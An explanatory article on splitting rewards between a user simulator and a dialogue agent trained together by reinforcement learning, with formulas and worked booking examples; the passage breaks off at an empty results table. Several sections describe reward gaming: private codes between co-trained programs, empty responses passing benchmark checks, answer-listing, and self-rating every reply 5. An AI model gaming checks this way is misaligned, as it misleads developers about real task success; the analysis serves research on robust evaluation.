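# Splitting rewards between a user simulator and a dialogue agent, and the risk that the two adapt only to each other

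## Two trained parties in one conversation

A task-oriented dialogue agent is a program that helps a person get something done through conversation, such as finding a restaurant or changing an order. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. This takes far more conversations than people can supply, so a second program, the user simulator, usually plays the customer. In most projects the simulator stays fixed while the agent learns. Some developers instead train both programs, at once or in turns, and reward both when the task succeeds. The pair can then complete many more tasks together than before, but the agent may not serve people any better, because it learned from a partner that was changing too.

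In a restaurant booking task, the simulator receives a user goal before the conversation starts, such as to find a Japanese restaurant in the city centre, book a table for two at seven on Friday, and get the phone number. The simulator has to state the constraints, which are the food, the area and the details of the table, and obtain the booking and the phone number. The dialogue agent does not see this goal, but it can search a database of restaurants, which the simulator cannot. The simulator opens by asking for Japanese food in the centre. The agent finds three matches and offers one. The simulator accepts and gives the day, the time and the number of guests. The agent makes the booking, then gives the phone number when the simulator asks for it. A checking program then compares the outcome with the user goal and records task success, usually as 1 if the booking meets every constraint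 and every request has an answer, and as 0 otherwise.

*Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (Takanobu, Liang and Huang, 2020) writes the user goal as G = (C, R), where C holds the constraints and R the requests. Only the user simulator has G and only the agent has the database, so each can get the other's information only by talking. Either one can therefore make the task fail. If the simulator leaves out the area, the agent may book a restaurant in the wrong part of town, and the final reward of 0 doesn't show which of them made the mistake. Their roles also differ, since the simulator has to state its needs completely and in a sensible order, while the agent has to answer accurately and promptly. For this reason, Takanobu and colleagues rejected simple self-play, in which one program plays both roles, and trained two separate programs.

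### How each side learns

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action a program can take, given the conversation so far. In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2017) built one neural network for the dialogue agent and another for the user simulator. The agent chose among 52 actions, such as confirming the type of food, and the simulator chose among 100. Templates turned each chosen action into a sentence.

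Rewards are numbers that arrive after a turn or at the end of the conversation. The return from a given turn is the sum of all rewards from that turn onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for each turn of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is a 1 at the end, an action three turns before the end has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return J:

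$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, R_k\big]$$

Here π_θ(a_k | s_k) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_k in state s_k. The state is the conversation up to turn k, plus the user goal for the simulator. R_k is the return from turn k, and 𝔼 is an average over many simulated conversations. The update makes each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Many implementations first subtract an average return, so that a below-average return makes the preceding actions less probable.

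Liu and Lane applied this formula twice, once to the agent's parameters and once to the simulator's, with the same return in both. It has no term for what a person would have said or understood, so it raises the probability of an odd action that happened to precede a successful booking just as it would for an ordinary one.

Starting from random behaviour would be almost hopeless, since a multi-domain task offers too many possible actions per turn to explore. Training therefore begins with supervised pretraining on recorded dialogues, in which each network reads a conversation up to some point and learns to predict what the party in its role did next. Takanobu and colleagues used MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 conversations between two people, one of whom followed an assigned goal. Liu and Lane trained on 1,612 restaurant dialogues between people and automated systems, so their simulator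 learned to imitate humans and their agent learned to imitate a machine. After pretraining, Liu and Lane's two programs could hold a conversation but completed only 35.3% of simulated tasks, and they were then trained with reinforcement learning. Any human habits a simulator or agent starts with come from pretraining, and a reward for task success alone does nothing to preserve them.

### Why developers simulate users, and why some train the simulator

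Researchers have long argued for simulated users. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) pointed out that annotated collections of real dialogues were far too small to cover the possible strategies, and that the best strategy might not appear in them. Testing on real people was expensive, made refinement slow, and could compare only a few hand-made strategies. A simulator can generate any number of conversations, including ones that no recorded system had.

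Even toy problems can require a very large number of practice dialogues. In *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game*, Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues (2015) studied a game with 1,000 states in which two players question each other to discover a secret number between one and five. They ran 500,000 practice dialogues for each of two learning algorithms, and Q-learning, the standard method, had still not settled on a stable policy. Modern methods start from better models, but Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, still describe human conversations as costly to collect, difficult to reproduce and hard to scale.

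The best-known rule-based simulator keeps an agenda, a stack of things the user still has to say, and uses handwritten rules to decide what comes off it next. Writing these rules is manageable for a single restaurant domain, but takes heavy expert labour for a trip that combines a hotel, a train and a dinner. Data-driven simulators replace the rules with a model learned from recorded dialogues, but they need a lot of labelled data, and the model has little to learn from where recordings are sparse. Liu and Lane judged that building a reliable simulator is "often as difficult as building a good dialog agent". Joint training appealed to them because a modest collection of dialogues is enough to start both programs, which then improve together through practice.

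*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that late in training, a fixed simulator can go on producing redundant conversations that no longer expose the agent's weaknesses. Once the agent can handle every customer who asks for Japanese food in the centre, another thousand such customers teach it very little. The paper's remedy is to have a coding agent watch the training run and edit the simulator's rules and prompts, along with the rewards and training settings. On ColBench, a benchmark of collaborative tasks, this raised a small model's success score to 0.600, from 0.200 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The argument is plausible, but so many things changed together that the result does not show how much of the gain came from changing the simulator.

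### Common payoffs and opposed interests

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result also depends on what the others do. Barlier and colleagues call a game purely cooperative when all players receive the same reward; this is also known as a common-payoff game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and games between these two extremes are general-sum. The restaurant booking is a common-payoff game if both programs receive the same reward at the end. If the developer adds a separate reward for each role, the two totals can differ and the game becomes general-sum in the strict sense, though both parties still gain from a completed booking.

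In negotiation, the two programs' rewards conflict at least partly. Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014), in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, trained two programs to divide fruit. Each apple was worth 300 points to one and 200 to the other, and each orange the reverse. The secret-number game of Barlier and colleagues is zero-sum, so whoever guesses correctly wins exactly what the opponent loses. A negotiator who is easy to mislead loses points, which gives both sides some reason to resist the other's peculiarities. Programs with a common payoff lack that reason, because both gain from a shortcut that gets the booking made, however strange it would look to a customer.

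### Co-adaptation, and two ways it can mislead

English and Heeman trained both sides of a furniture-arranging dialogue in 2005 and reported trouble getting the two policies to converge. The term co-adaptation came into dialogue research some years later. In *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues proposed building a simulator by inferring the reward that would explain recorded behaviour. In *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, first presented in 2012, the same researchers let the simulator and dialogue agent keep adapting to each other. Georgila and colleagues write that the rewards of both parties were inferred from a collection of dialogues.

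Chandramohan and colleagues saw mutual adaptation as a merit. They credited people's ability to adapt to each other during a conversation with much of what makes human dialogue natural. This is a persuasive reason to build systems that adapt to people, but a weaker reason to expect good results from two programs adapting to each other. Rewards inferred from human dialogues may keep the simulator's aims close to human ones, whereas a reward based only on task success does nothing to constrain them.

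Barlier and colleagues describe co-adaptation as a feedback loop in which both parties learn how to act at the same time, each from what the other does. This is easy to confuse with the simpler case of an agent that exploits a fixed simulator.

An agent can learn to exploit a simulator even when the simulator isn't learning. If a frozen simulator always accepts the first restaurant offered, the agent can stop checking whether the customer likes it and lose no reward until it meets a customer who would refuse. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) provides early measurements from negotiations over books, hats and balls, in which each side could earn up to 10 points. The agent practised against a frozen model that imitated human negotiators, and afterwards beat it by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, it scored 4.3 to their 5.0. Most of what the agent gained in training worked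 only against its training partner. Some drop was to be expected because people are harder opponents, but the purely imitative model fell only from 5.4 points to 4.7 with people, while the trained agent fell by 2.8.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated the simulator's effect by training copies of one assistant in the same way against different simulators, each of which stayed fixed during training. They then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. The assistant trained against it earned rising rewards in their conversations, but people preferred that assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator was instead a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the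 trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

Two-sided drift requires both programs to learn. Suppose the simulator starts asking for somewhere cheap whenever its goal calls for Japanese food, and the agent starts searching for Japanese restaurants when it receives that request. A frozen simulator could never develop its half of this habit. When both programs learn, every successful booking strengthens both halves, and the task-success score stays perfect even though the agent would send a customer who wants a cheap meal to a Japanese restaurant. Lewis and colleagues froze their agent's practice partner because they had found that updating both negotiators led the pair away from human language. They mention this in a single sentence and give no measurement. The negotiators' interests partly conflicted, so a conflict of interest evidently doesn't guarantee that two programs won't drift.

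If a simulator doesn't change during training, the agent can still exploit its faults, but a developer can look for those faults in advance. A simulator that drifts may pass every comparison with human users before training and fail them all afterwards. Joint training can cause both problems at once, because the agent can exploit the simulator's weaknesses while the simulator is changing.

### Language models in both roles

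In current systems, both parties are usually large language models. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for training such models, orders simulated users by difficulty, from cooperative customers with a clear task to vague and emotional ones. Joint training is still less common than training the two separately. Phan and colleagues, for instance, first train a simulator on human conversations, then freeze it while the agent learns. This prevents the two from adapting to each other during the agent's training, though the agent can still exploit the simulator's errors.

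User simulators may give an agent a good deal to exploit. Phan and colleagues tested one fixed agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a set of customer-service tasks called τ-bench, changing only the user. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when three leading commercial models played the customer. It had not practised against any of these simulators for the comparison, so the gap measures how much easier they are than people before an agent learns to exploit them. Simulators trained to play users came closer to the result with real people, with errors of at most 10.3 percentage points.

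Using language models also gives the two parties more ways to drift. In Liu and Lane's system, templates fixed the wording, so the two programs could become odd only in their choice of actions and details. A language model generates every word, so reinforcement learning can change its wording as well as its strategy.

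## How each party's reward is computed from the instructions and the outcome

To score a restaurant booking, Takanobu and colleagues check the constraints with a match rate and the requests with inform recall, the share of requested details that the agent supplied. Task success z is all or nothing:

$$z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if match rate} = 1 \text{ and inform recall} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

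A booking that meets four of its five constraints scores 0, as does a conversation with no booking. Liu and Lane instead check the agent's running estimate of the user's goal. The task succeeds when every value in that estimate matches the real goal and the agent has fulfilled every request.

Customer-service tasks for language models usually compare databases instead. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give the simulator a written instruction and the agent a set of tools for reading and changing a shop's or airline's records. In one task the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know the saving each way. The shop's rules leave one correct result, in which the agent returns the bottle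 and tells her two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is a product of two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts. The conversation can take any route, but the database comparison works only if the instruction allows only one final state. If the instruction doesn't state a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might pick a different card in each run. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguities.

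These checks are fast and objective, but an agent can pass them without serving the customer. Some τ-bench tasks ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the expected database is the same as the original. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent can also pass a search for required strings by listing every possible answer, or by mentioning the right figure only to deny it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the database can be correct even if the agent broke the shop's policy, for example by processing the return before the customer confirmed it.

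Developers sometimes loosen the check further to make learning easier. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on the τ-bench tasks but dropped the requirement that they mention particular information, because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent trained this way earns full reward for returning Mei Davis's bottle even if it never tells her what she would save.

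### What counts as the right outcome

The checks above compare the outcome with the user goal as the developer wrote it. If the simulator forgets to mention the city centre, the agent fails for ignoring a requirement it was never given. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, reports an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in the retail tasks, with critical errors at 12%. In its new telecom tasks, where software restricts what the customer can do, the rates were 16% and 6%.

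In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the problem deliberately by replacing random sentences in the simulator's replies with a marker meaning "inaudible", while leaving the goal and the reward unchanged. With about two in five sentences missing, one small agent's success rate on τ²-Bench fell from 53.9% to 41.2%.

Judging the agent against the full goal is still reasonable, because a customer who forgets to mention the city centre still wants to eat there, and the agent then has a reason to ask. For joint training, the check's main weakness is that it ignores how the two communicated, so a pair that uses "cheap" to mean Japanese food still passes. The simulator can also state every detail in its opening sentence, a shortcut that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns about when the reward measures only task coverage.

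A developer can instead compare the outcome with what the simulator said. The agent then succeeds if it books what the simulator asked for, even if the request was incomplete. This also discourages the private habit just described, as long as the checking program interprets "cheap" in its ordinary sense, because an expensive Japanese restaurant no longer matches the request. But the agent gains nothing by asking about further constraints, and each constraint the simulator leaves out makes its task easier.

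Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, tried judging the agent and the simulator by separate standards. The agent succeeded if it respected every constraint it heard, and the simulator succeeded if it stated its whole goal, whatever the agent then did. Overall performance was worse than when both were judged by a common standard, though the paper gives no figures. Each party stopped doing the part of its job that helped only the other, so the agent asked few questions and the simulator didn't repeat its constraints after a wrong offer.

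The assistant's reward can also come from the simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators to write a private evaluation before each new message. The evaluation includes a first-person thought about the assistant's last reply and a rating from 1 to 5, which serves as the assistant's reward. This removed the need for a separate judging model and cut the computation for a training run by more than half, with competitive results.

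The ratings were only moderately accurate. On conversations held back from training, their rank correlation with the reference ratings was between 0.39 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reference ratings were also indirect, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred them from logs of real conversations.

A user can judge only what they can see, and Naous and colleagues deliberately restrict the simulator's thoughts to that. An agent that falsely claims to have made a booking could therefore still get a 5. If the simulator and agent were trained jointly with the rating as a shared reward, the simulator could take a much simpler shortcut and raise both rewards by giving every reply a 5.

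An outside judge, usually another language model that reads the conversation, does not share in the reward. It can check things that a database doesn't record, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before making a change. τ²-Bench supports such checks with plain-language statements that must be true of the conversation. The two trained parties may still learn phrasing that the judge scores too highly. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a judge's accuracy, consistency, agreement with people and resistance to manipulation before relying on it. Naous and colleagues also object that an outside judge's scores may poorly match the user's experience of the conversation.

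### One reward for both parties

The simplest reward split pays both parties the same amount at the end, minus a small cost for each turn:

$$R_U = R_A = \begin{cases} s - cT & \text{if } z = 1 \\ -f - cT & \text{if } z = 0 \end{cases}$$

R_U is the simulator's total reward and R_A is the agent's. T is the number of turns, c is the cost of one turn, and s and f are the amounts for success and failure. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (Tseng, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares this design with one other, with reward values tuned between −5 and 5. The turn cost discourages rambling, but the reward doesn't show which turn went wrong or which party took it.

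Liu and Lane's reward gives feedback after every turn. A scoring function D compares the true goal with the agent's current estimate of it, and both parties receive the change in the score:

$$\text{score}_k = D(g^U_k, g^A_k), \qquad r_k = \text{score}_k - \text{score}_{k-1}$$

Here g^U_k is the true goal at turn k and g^A_k is the agent's estimate. Suppose D counts the correct values in the estimate. If the simulator asks for Japanese food and the agent understands, D rises from 0 to 1 and both earn 1. If the simulator then asks for the centre of the city and the agent records the north, D stays at 1 and both earn 0. When the simulator corrects the mistake, both earn another 1. If the agent later replaced "Japanese" with "Italian" in its estimate, both would lose 1.

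Added up over the conversation, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k = \text{score}_K - \text{score}_0$$

The undiscounted total therefore depends only on how well the agent understands the goal at the end. The main benefit of turn-by-turn rewards is that each party learns immediately whether the last exchange helped. Discounting also makes early understanding worth more than late understanding.

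This reward is given for conveying the goal to the agent, by whatever means. A code that conveys "Japanese" gets the same reward as the word itself, and so does a lucky guess by the agent. Liu and Lane knew that the pair might end up "exploiting the game". Partly to prevent this, they had the simulator sample its actions from its learned probabilities during evaluation instead of always choosing the most likely one. Sampling makes the simulator less predictable, but it doesn't change which behavior is rewarded during training. They also describe a conventional alternative, in which both parties receive a positive or negative reward at the end of the dialogue, discounted back to the earlier turns.

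### Separate rewards for separate jobs

Papangelis and colleagues keep a shared reward for success but give each party its own penalty. The simulator loses reward for each request in its goal that it never makes, and the agent for each request that it leaves unanswered:

$$R_U = s(z) - cT - p\,n_{\text{unexpressed}}$$
$$R_A = s(z) - cT - q\,n_{\text{unanswered}}$$

s(z) is positive for success and negative for failure, p and q are the penalty sizes, and each n is a count. If the simulator never asks for the phone number, both parties lose the success reward, but only the simulator receives the extra penalty. That penalty covers requests but not constraints, so if the simulator leaves out the city centre constraint, it receives no penalty beyond the one both parties share for failing.

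In their second design, Tseng and colleagues replaced the shared reward with rules that score every turn. The agent earns a positive reward if it asks for a detail it hasn't asked for before, successfully offers something such as a restaurant, or correctly answers all the user's questions about it. The simulator earns a positive reward if it gives new information, asks about something new, or replies correctly to the agent's question. A turn that does none of these earns a negative reward.

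The learning rule credits each turn's reward only to the actions in that turn, so neither party is rewarded for the final booking. The rules for rewarding each turn are an imperfect substitute for that reward. An agent can get a positive reward for asking a new but pointless question, and a simulator gets the same reward for stating one new constraint as for stating four.

Takanobu and colleagues combine both ideas. Only the dialogue agent receives the system reward, only the simulator receives the user reward, and both receive the global reward. The system reward penalises the agent for an empty action or for failing to answer a request immediately. At the end of the dialogue, it adds a success reward that compares the outcome with the goal as the simulator described it. The user reward penalises the simulator for an empty action or for making a request while it still has constraints to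 state. Its final part depends on whether the simulator has expressed all its constraints and requests. The global reward consists of a penalty for each turn, a bonus for completing the part of the goal in each domain, such as the restaurant or the train, and a success reward that uses the true goal.

The published values are −5 for an empty action, −1 for each of the other penalties, and +5 for each completed domain. The two success rewards and the reward for full expression are each +20 if earned and −5 if not. Each party tries to maximise its own reward plus the global reward.

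### Three bookings under the published values

The restaurant booking has a single domain, so it can earn one bonus of 5. Suppose the conversation takes five turns, neither party produces an empty action, and the simulator asks for the phone number in the last turn. In the first of three versions, everything goes well. In the second, the simulator never mentions the city centre, and the agent books a Japanese restaurant elsewhere that meets all the other constraints. In the third, the simulator expresses all its constraints and requests, but the agent ignores the request for the phone number.

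| | Successful booking | Simulator omits the area | Agent ignores the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: five turns | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Global: completed domain | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Global: success on the true goal | +20 | −5 | −5 |
| Agent: late answer | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent: success on the user's description | +20 | +20 | −5 |
| Simulator: request made too early | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Simulator: full expression | +20 | −5 | +20 |
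| **Agent's total** | **40** | **10** | **−16** |
| **Simulator's total** | **40** | **−16** | **10** |

In the second version, the simulator receives a penalty of 1 because it asks for the phone number while the area is still unstated. These totals leave out discounting, which would change them little. Takanobu and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward of 20 in the fifth turn is worth about 19.2 when discounted to the first turn.

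With the global reward alone, both parties would receive −10 in either failure, regardless of which was at fault. The role-specific rewards create a 26-point difference between the two parties. Giving both parties the sum of all three rewards, as Takanobu and colleagues do in one comparison, removes this difference. Both would then receive 60 for the successful booking and 4 for either failure.

In the second version, the agent still earns its own success reward of 20, although the customer has a table in the wrong part of town. The agent did what the simulator asked, and a penalty would teach it that following the request was a mistake. The global reward gives the agent a reason to ask about the area, since it would otherwise earn 20 whether or not it asked. When the global reward is included, a question that uncovers the missing constraint and leads to the right booking raises the agent's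 total from 10 to 40, less 1 for an extra turn.

Luck can also affect the rewards. If the agent happens to choose a restaurant in the city centre without being told the area, the global reward rises to 20. The agent then receives 40, the same as if the simulator had described the goal properly, and the simulator receives 14.

With the same values, a private habit would lower both parties' rewards. Suppose that the simulator says "cheap" when its goal is Japanese food, and the agent books an expensive Japanese restaurant that meets the goal. If the dialogue takes five turns, the global reward is still 20. But the simulator left a constraint unexpressed and then asked for the phone number too early, so its total is 14. The agent's total is 15 because the restaurant doesn't match the simulator's description. Each would earn 40 if both used the words normally.

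Under a shared reward for success, the habit would not lower either program's reward. However, the protection covers only what the checking program can recognise. Takanobu's two programs exchange structured actions, and software fills in values such as "Japanese" from the goal, so the simulator can omit a constraint but can't swap one value for another. Liu and Lane's simulator generates the values itself, so it could swap them.

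### What changing the weights does

These designs are all versions of one formula. For party i, either the agent or the simulator,

$$R_i = \alpha_i S + \beta_i L_i - \kappa_i C_i$$

S is the shared success, L_i measures how well party i did its own job, and C_i counts what the party is penalized for, such as turns and empty actions. The weights α, β and κ apply to these three terms in that order. A purely shared reward sets β to 0, and the turn-level rules of Tseng and colleagues set α to 0. Multiplying all of one party's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best for it, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

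The example of the missing area shows how these proportions affect behaviour. Under Takanobu's values, an agent that asks whether the customer has further constraints loses 1 for the extra turn and gains 30 if the answer rescues the booking, so it should ask whenever the chance of that is above one in thirty, or about 3%. If the developer cut the global rewards for success and for completed domains to a tenth, the gain would be 3 and the agent should ask only when the chance is above a third. Raising the turn penalty to 10 and keeping the other rewards the same has the same effect. Under either setting, the agent would often have a higher expected reward if it didn't ask, and more customers would end up with the wrong table.

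A large penalty per turn also encourages the simulator to state its whole goal at once, which few customers do. Putting more weight on full expression encourages this too, because the simulator is rewarded for mentioning every detail, whether or not it has come up.

The two parties' rewards can also give different weights to shared success. If the simulator gets no reward for the final booking, it gains nothing from a private code that helps the agent, which removes one route to co-adaptation. But it also has no reason to correct a wrong offer. Rewarding shared success encourages the parties to help each other, but they can do so in ways that a real customer never would. Papangelis and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they judged the two parties separately.

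### Written instructions and tools

The formula carries over to language models with few changes. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, trained a voice agent for customer service, while a frozen copy of the same model played the caller. Success is a product of up to five checks, each scored 1 or 0:

- whether the final database matches the expected one
- whether the agent's replies contain the required information
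- whether the agent called the required tools with the right details
- whether the caller's device ends in the right state
- whether certain plain-language statements about the conversation are true.

Each task uses only the checks that apply to it. Fan and colleagues then add 0.1 for every successful tool call and subtract 0.1 for every failed one. Before discounting, the agent's total is

$$R_A = \prod_{c} r_c + 0.1\,(n_{\text{successful}} - n_{\text{failed}})$$

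Here r_c is the result of check c and each n counts tool calls. The product is the shared success S, although only the agent receives it. The second part is the agent's role-specific reward, with a weight of 0.1. Fan and colleagues added this role-specific reward because their training method learns from differences between several attempts at the same task. When every attempt failed, all scored 0 and the agent learned nothing. Under the success check alone, scores differed within only 16% of the groups of attempts, compared with 99.6% once tool calls counted.

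An agent could exploit the weights, since ten successful but needless lookups earn as much reward as completing the task. The trained agent used fewer turns than before, so it doesn't seem to have done this.

Small rewards for intermediate steps can still do harm. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) began with values that looked sensible, including 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for a change to the database outside the expected list. A model trained with these rewards passed 54% of the airline tasks, while the same model trained only on the outcome passed 68%. They attribute about 70% of this 14-point gap to a difference in the learning rate, so the rewards explain only a small part of it. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed conversations, so rewarding them gave the agent no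 information about success. Modecrua and colleagues reduced that reward to 0, turned the 0.1 into a penalty, and eventually reached 69.5%.

Neither of these two schemes rewards the simulator. Phan and colleagues do reward their simulator, but only before the agent's training begins. To reward both parties during the same conversations, as Takanobu and colleagues do, a developer would first have to turn the written instruction into something a program can check.

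Parts of Mei Davis's instruction are easy to turn into rewards. She has to ask for one return and two exchanges, and find out how much the return and the exchanges would each save her. Her preference for the larger saving is harder to reward, because it matters only if the agent says it can't do both. A reward for mentioning everything in the instruction would encourage the simulator to state this preference unprompted. The instruction also describes her as sad, in debt and very brief. These traits can't be checked against the shop's database, and being brief conflicts with mentioning everything.

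Rewarding the agent for doing what the customer actually said would also require an expected database for each way the simulator might misdescribe its goal. τ-bench supplies only a hand-annotated one for the true goal. An outside judge could score the other cases, but it would have the weaknesses that such judges have.

Splitting the reward is harder still when the customer also has tools. In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the simulated customer can change settings on a phone, such as airplane mode, and the agent succeeds if the phone works at the end. Barres and colleagues use these tasks to test the agent, and they design the simulator to act only when the agent asks it to. If a developer trained both parties on the same check, the simulator could learn to switch off airplane mode without being asked. Both would then earn the full reward, though the agent would have learned nothing about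 guiding a customer who doesn't know what is wrong. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward the simulator for following the agent's instructions, not for repairing the phone.

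## How the rewards update the two policies, and what splitting them achieved

Takanobu and colleagues give an example of a failed conversation in which the user goal covered a train and a restaurant. The simulator never asked when the train would arrive, and the agent never booked the restaurant. The only feedback was a task success of 0. Working out which actions deserve the reward or penalty is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes it as the core bottleneck when the only feedback is a result at the end, and argues that it gets harder as tasks grow longer and involve more parties.

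A conversation can fail even when neither party's decision is at fault. Papangelis and colleagues used separate networks to choose actions, put them into words and interpret the other party's words. In one training conversation, the agent correctly decided to give the phone number, but its language network produced a postcode instead. If the conversation then fails, the penalty also applies to the correct decision.

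When the simulator and the agent share a single reward at the end of a conversation, the policy-gradient formula applies nearly the same return to every action by either one. If the simulator leaves out the area and the booking fails, the update makes all the agent's actions less probable, including the good ones. These errors tend to cancel over many conversations, because good actions still precede success more often than bad ones do. Liu and Lane note that their gradient estimate is correct on average but may vary widely from sample to sample.

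Each party can therefore learn its own job from a shared reward, but it learns slowly if its partner is unreliable. Suppose the simulator states its whole goal in only half of the conversations. A good action by the agent can then help only in that half, so its average effect on success is half as large. With the same amount of random variation, detecting that effect takes about four times as many conversations.

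A shared reward can also teach one party to do less. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that it can encourage free-riding in teams of language models, since a member that contributes nothing is still rewarded when the others succeed. In the restaurant task, an agent that never asks questions loses no reward as long as the simulator volunteers every detail.

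### A partner that keeps changing

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the same action in the same situation has the same average result throughout training. Joint training breaks this assumption, a problem known as non-stationarity. Suppose the simulator often forgets to mention the area, so the agent learns to ask about it. If the simulator then learns to mention the area unprompted, the agent's question, which used to help, wastes a turn.

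The most direct method is to update both policies after each batch of conversations, although each then learns from slightly outdated experience. Liu and Lane instead held one party fixed for 100 conversations while the other learned, then swapped them, and continued until the policies settled. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) switched every 200.

In *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022) switched only once between training the two policies. They trained the simulator for 12,800 conversations with a fixed agent, then froze the simulator and trained the agent for another 12,800.

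Within a block, the learner faces an ordinary problem because its partner is stable. But the partner still changes between blocks, and a long block gives the learner more time to specialise in one version of it. If training switches only once, neither party's partner changes while it trains, but the simulator has already adapted to the agent's earlier behaviour by the time the agent starts to learn.

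Alternation was not enough for Papangelis and colleagues. Their deep policy-gradient agents did worse than agents trained only on recorded dialogues, even when the two took turns. They had more success with WoLF-PHC, a method whose name stands for "win or learn fast" policy hill-climbing. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state, and at every step shifts a little probability towards the action with the highest estimate. The size δ of the shift depends on how the current policy π compares with π̃, the average of the policies the party has used so far. Let v(π) be the average of the estimates Q(s, a) in the current state, weighted by the probability that π gives each action, and let v(π̃) be the same for π̃. Then

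$$\delta = \begin{cases} \delta_w & \text{if } v(\pi) > v(\tilde{\pi}) \\ \delta_l & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A party is "winning" when its current policy is expected to earn more than its own past average, so both parties can win at once. A winning party updates its policy at a learning rate δ_w, which is smaller than the rate δ_l used when losing, so its partner has time to adjust. The method has to count visits to every state, which was feasible in a restaurant task with 23 actions but is much harder with several domains.

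### Three value estimates instead of one

For the larger MultiWOZ task, Takanobu and colleagues used an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that predicts V(s), the return still to come from state s. After each turn, the method computes an advantage, which measures how much better the turn went than the critic predicted:

$$A(s) = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward for the turn and s′ is the next state. The policy can learn from the advantage without waiting for the conversation to end, and the estimate varies less than a full return does.

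Their Hybrid Value Network has three critics. One predicts the agent's role-specific rewards from the information available to the agent, and another predicts the simulator's from the information available to the simulator. The third predicts the global rewards from both sets of information, so it has access to both the user goal and the database results, but only during training. In use, each policy receives only its own side's information. The critics learn by reducing the squared difference between V(s) and the target r + γV(s′). To keep the target steady, a second copy of the network supplies V(s′) and changes only once every 400 training steps.

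Each policy then receives its own advantage plus the global one:

$$\nabla_\phi J_{\text{agent}} = \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a^{A} \mid s^{A})\,\big[A^{\text{agent}} + A^{\text{global}}\big]$$
$$\nabla_\omega J_{\text{sim}} = \nabla_\omega \log \mu_\omega(a^{U} \mid s^{U})\,\big[A^{\text{sim}} + A^{\text{global}}\big]$$

The agent's policy is π with parameters φ, and the simulator's is μ with parameters ω. The superscripts A and U mark the actions and states of the agent and the simulated user.

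In the booking where the simulator never mentions the city centre, suppose that before the last turn the critics predict 15 more for the agent, 12 for the simulator and 10 in global rewards. Under the published values, the last turn brings 20, −6 and −6 respectively. The dialogue then ends, so the three advantages are 5, −18 and −16. Adding the global advantage to each party's own gives the agent's update a weight of −11 and the simulator's a weight of −34, so the simulator's last action loses far more probability than the agent's. A single critic for the pooled reward would have predicted 37 when the actual reward was 8, giving both updates a weight of −29.

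### Success between trained partners

Six studies from 2017 to 2022 measured how often a pair completed simulated tasks. The first two used restaurant dialogues and the others used MultiWOZ. The figures are percentages and are comparable only within a row, since models and tasks differed.

| | Supervised training only | Agent trained alone | Both trained, shared reward | Both trained, role-specific rewards |
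|---|---|---|---|---|
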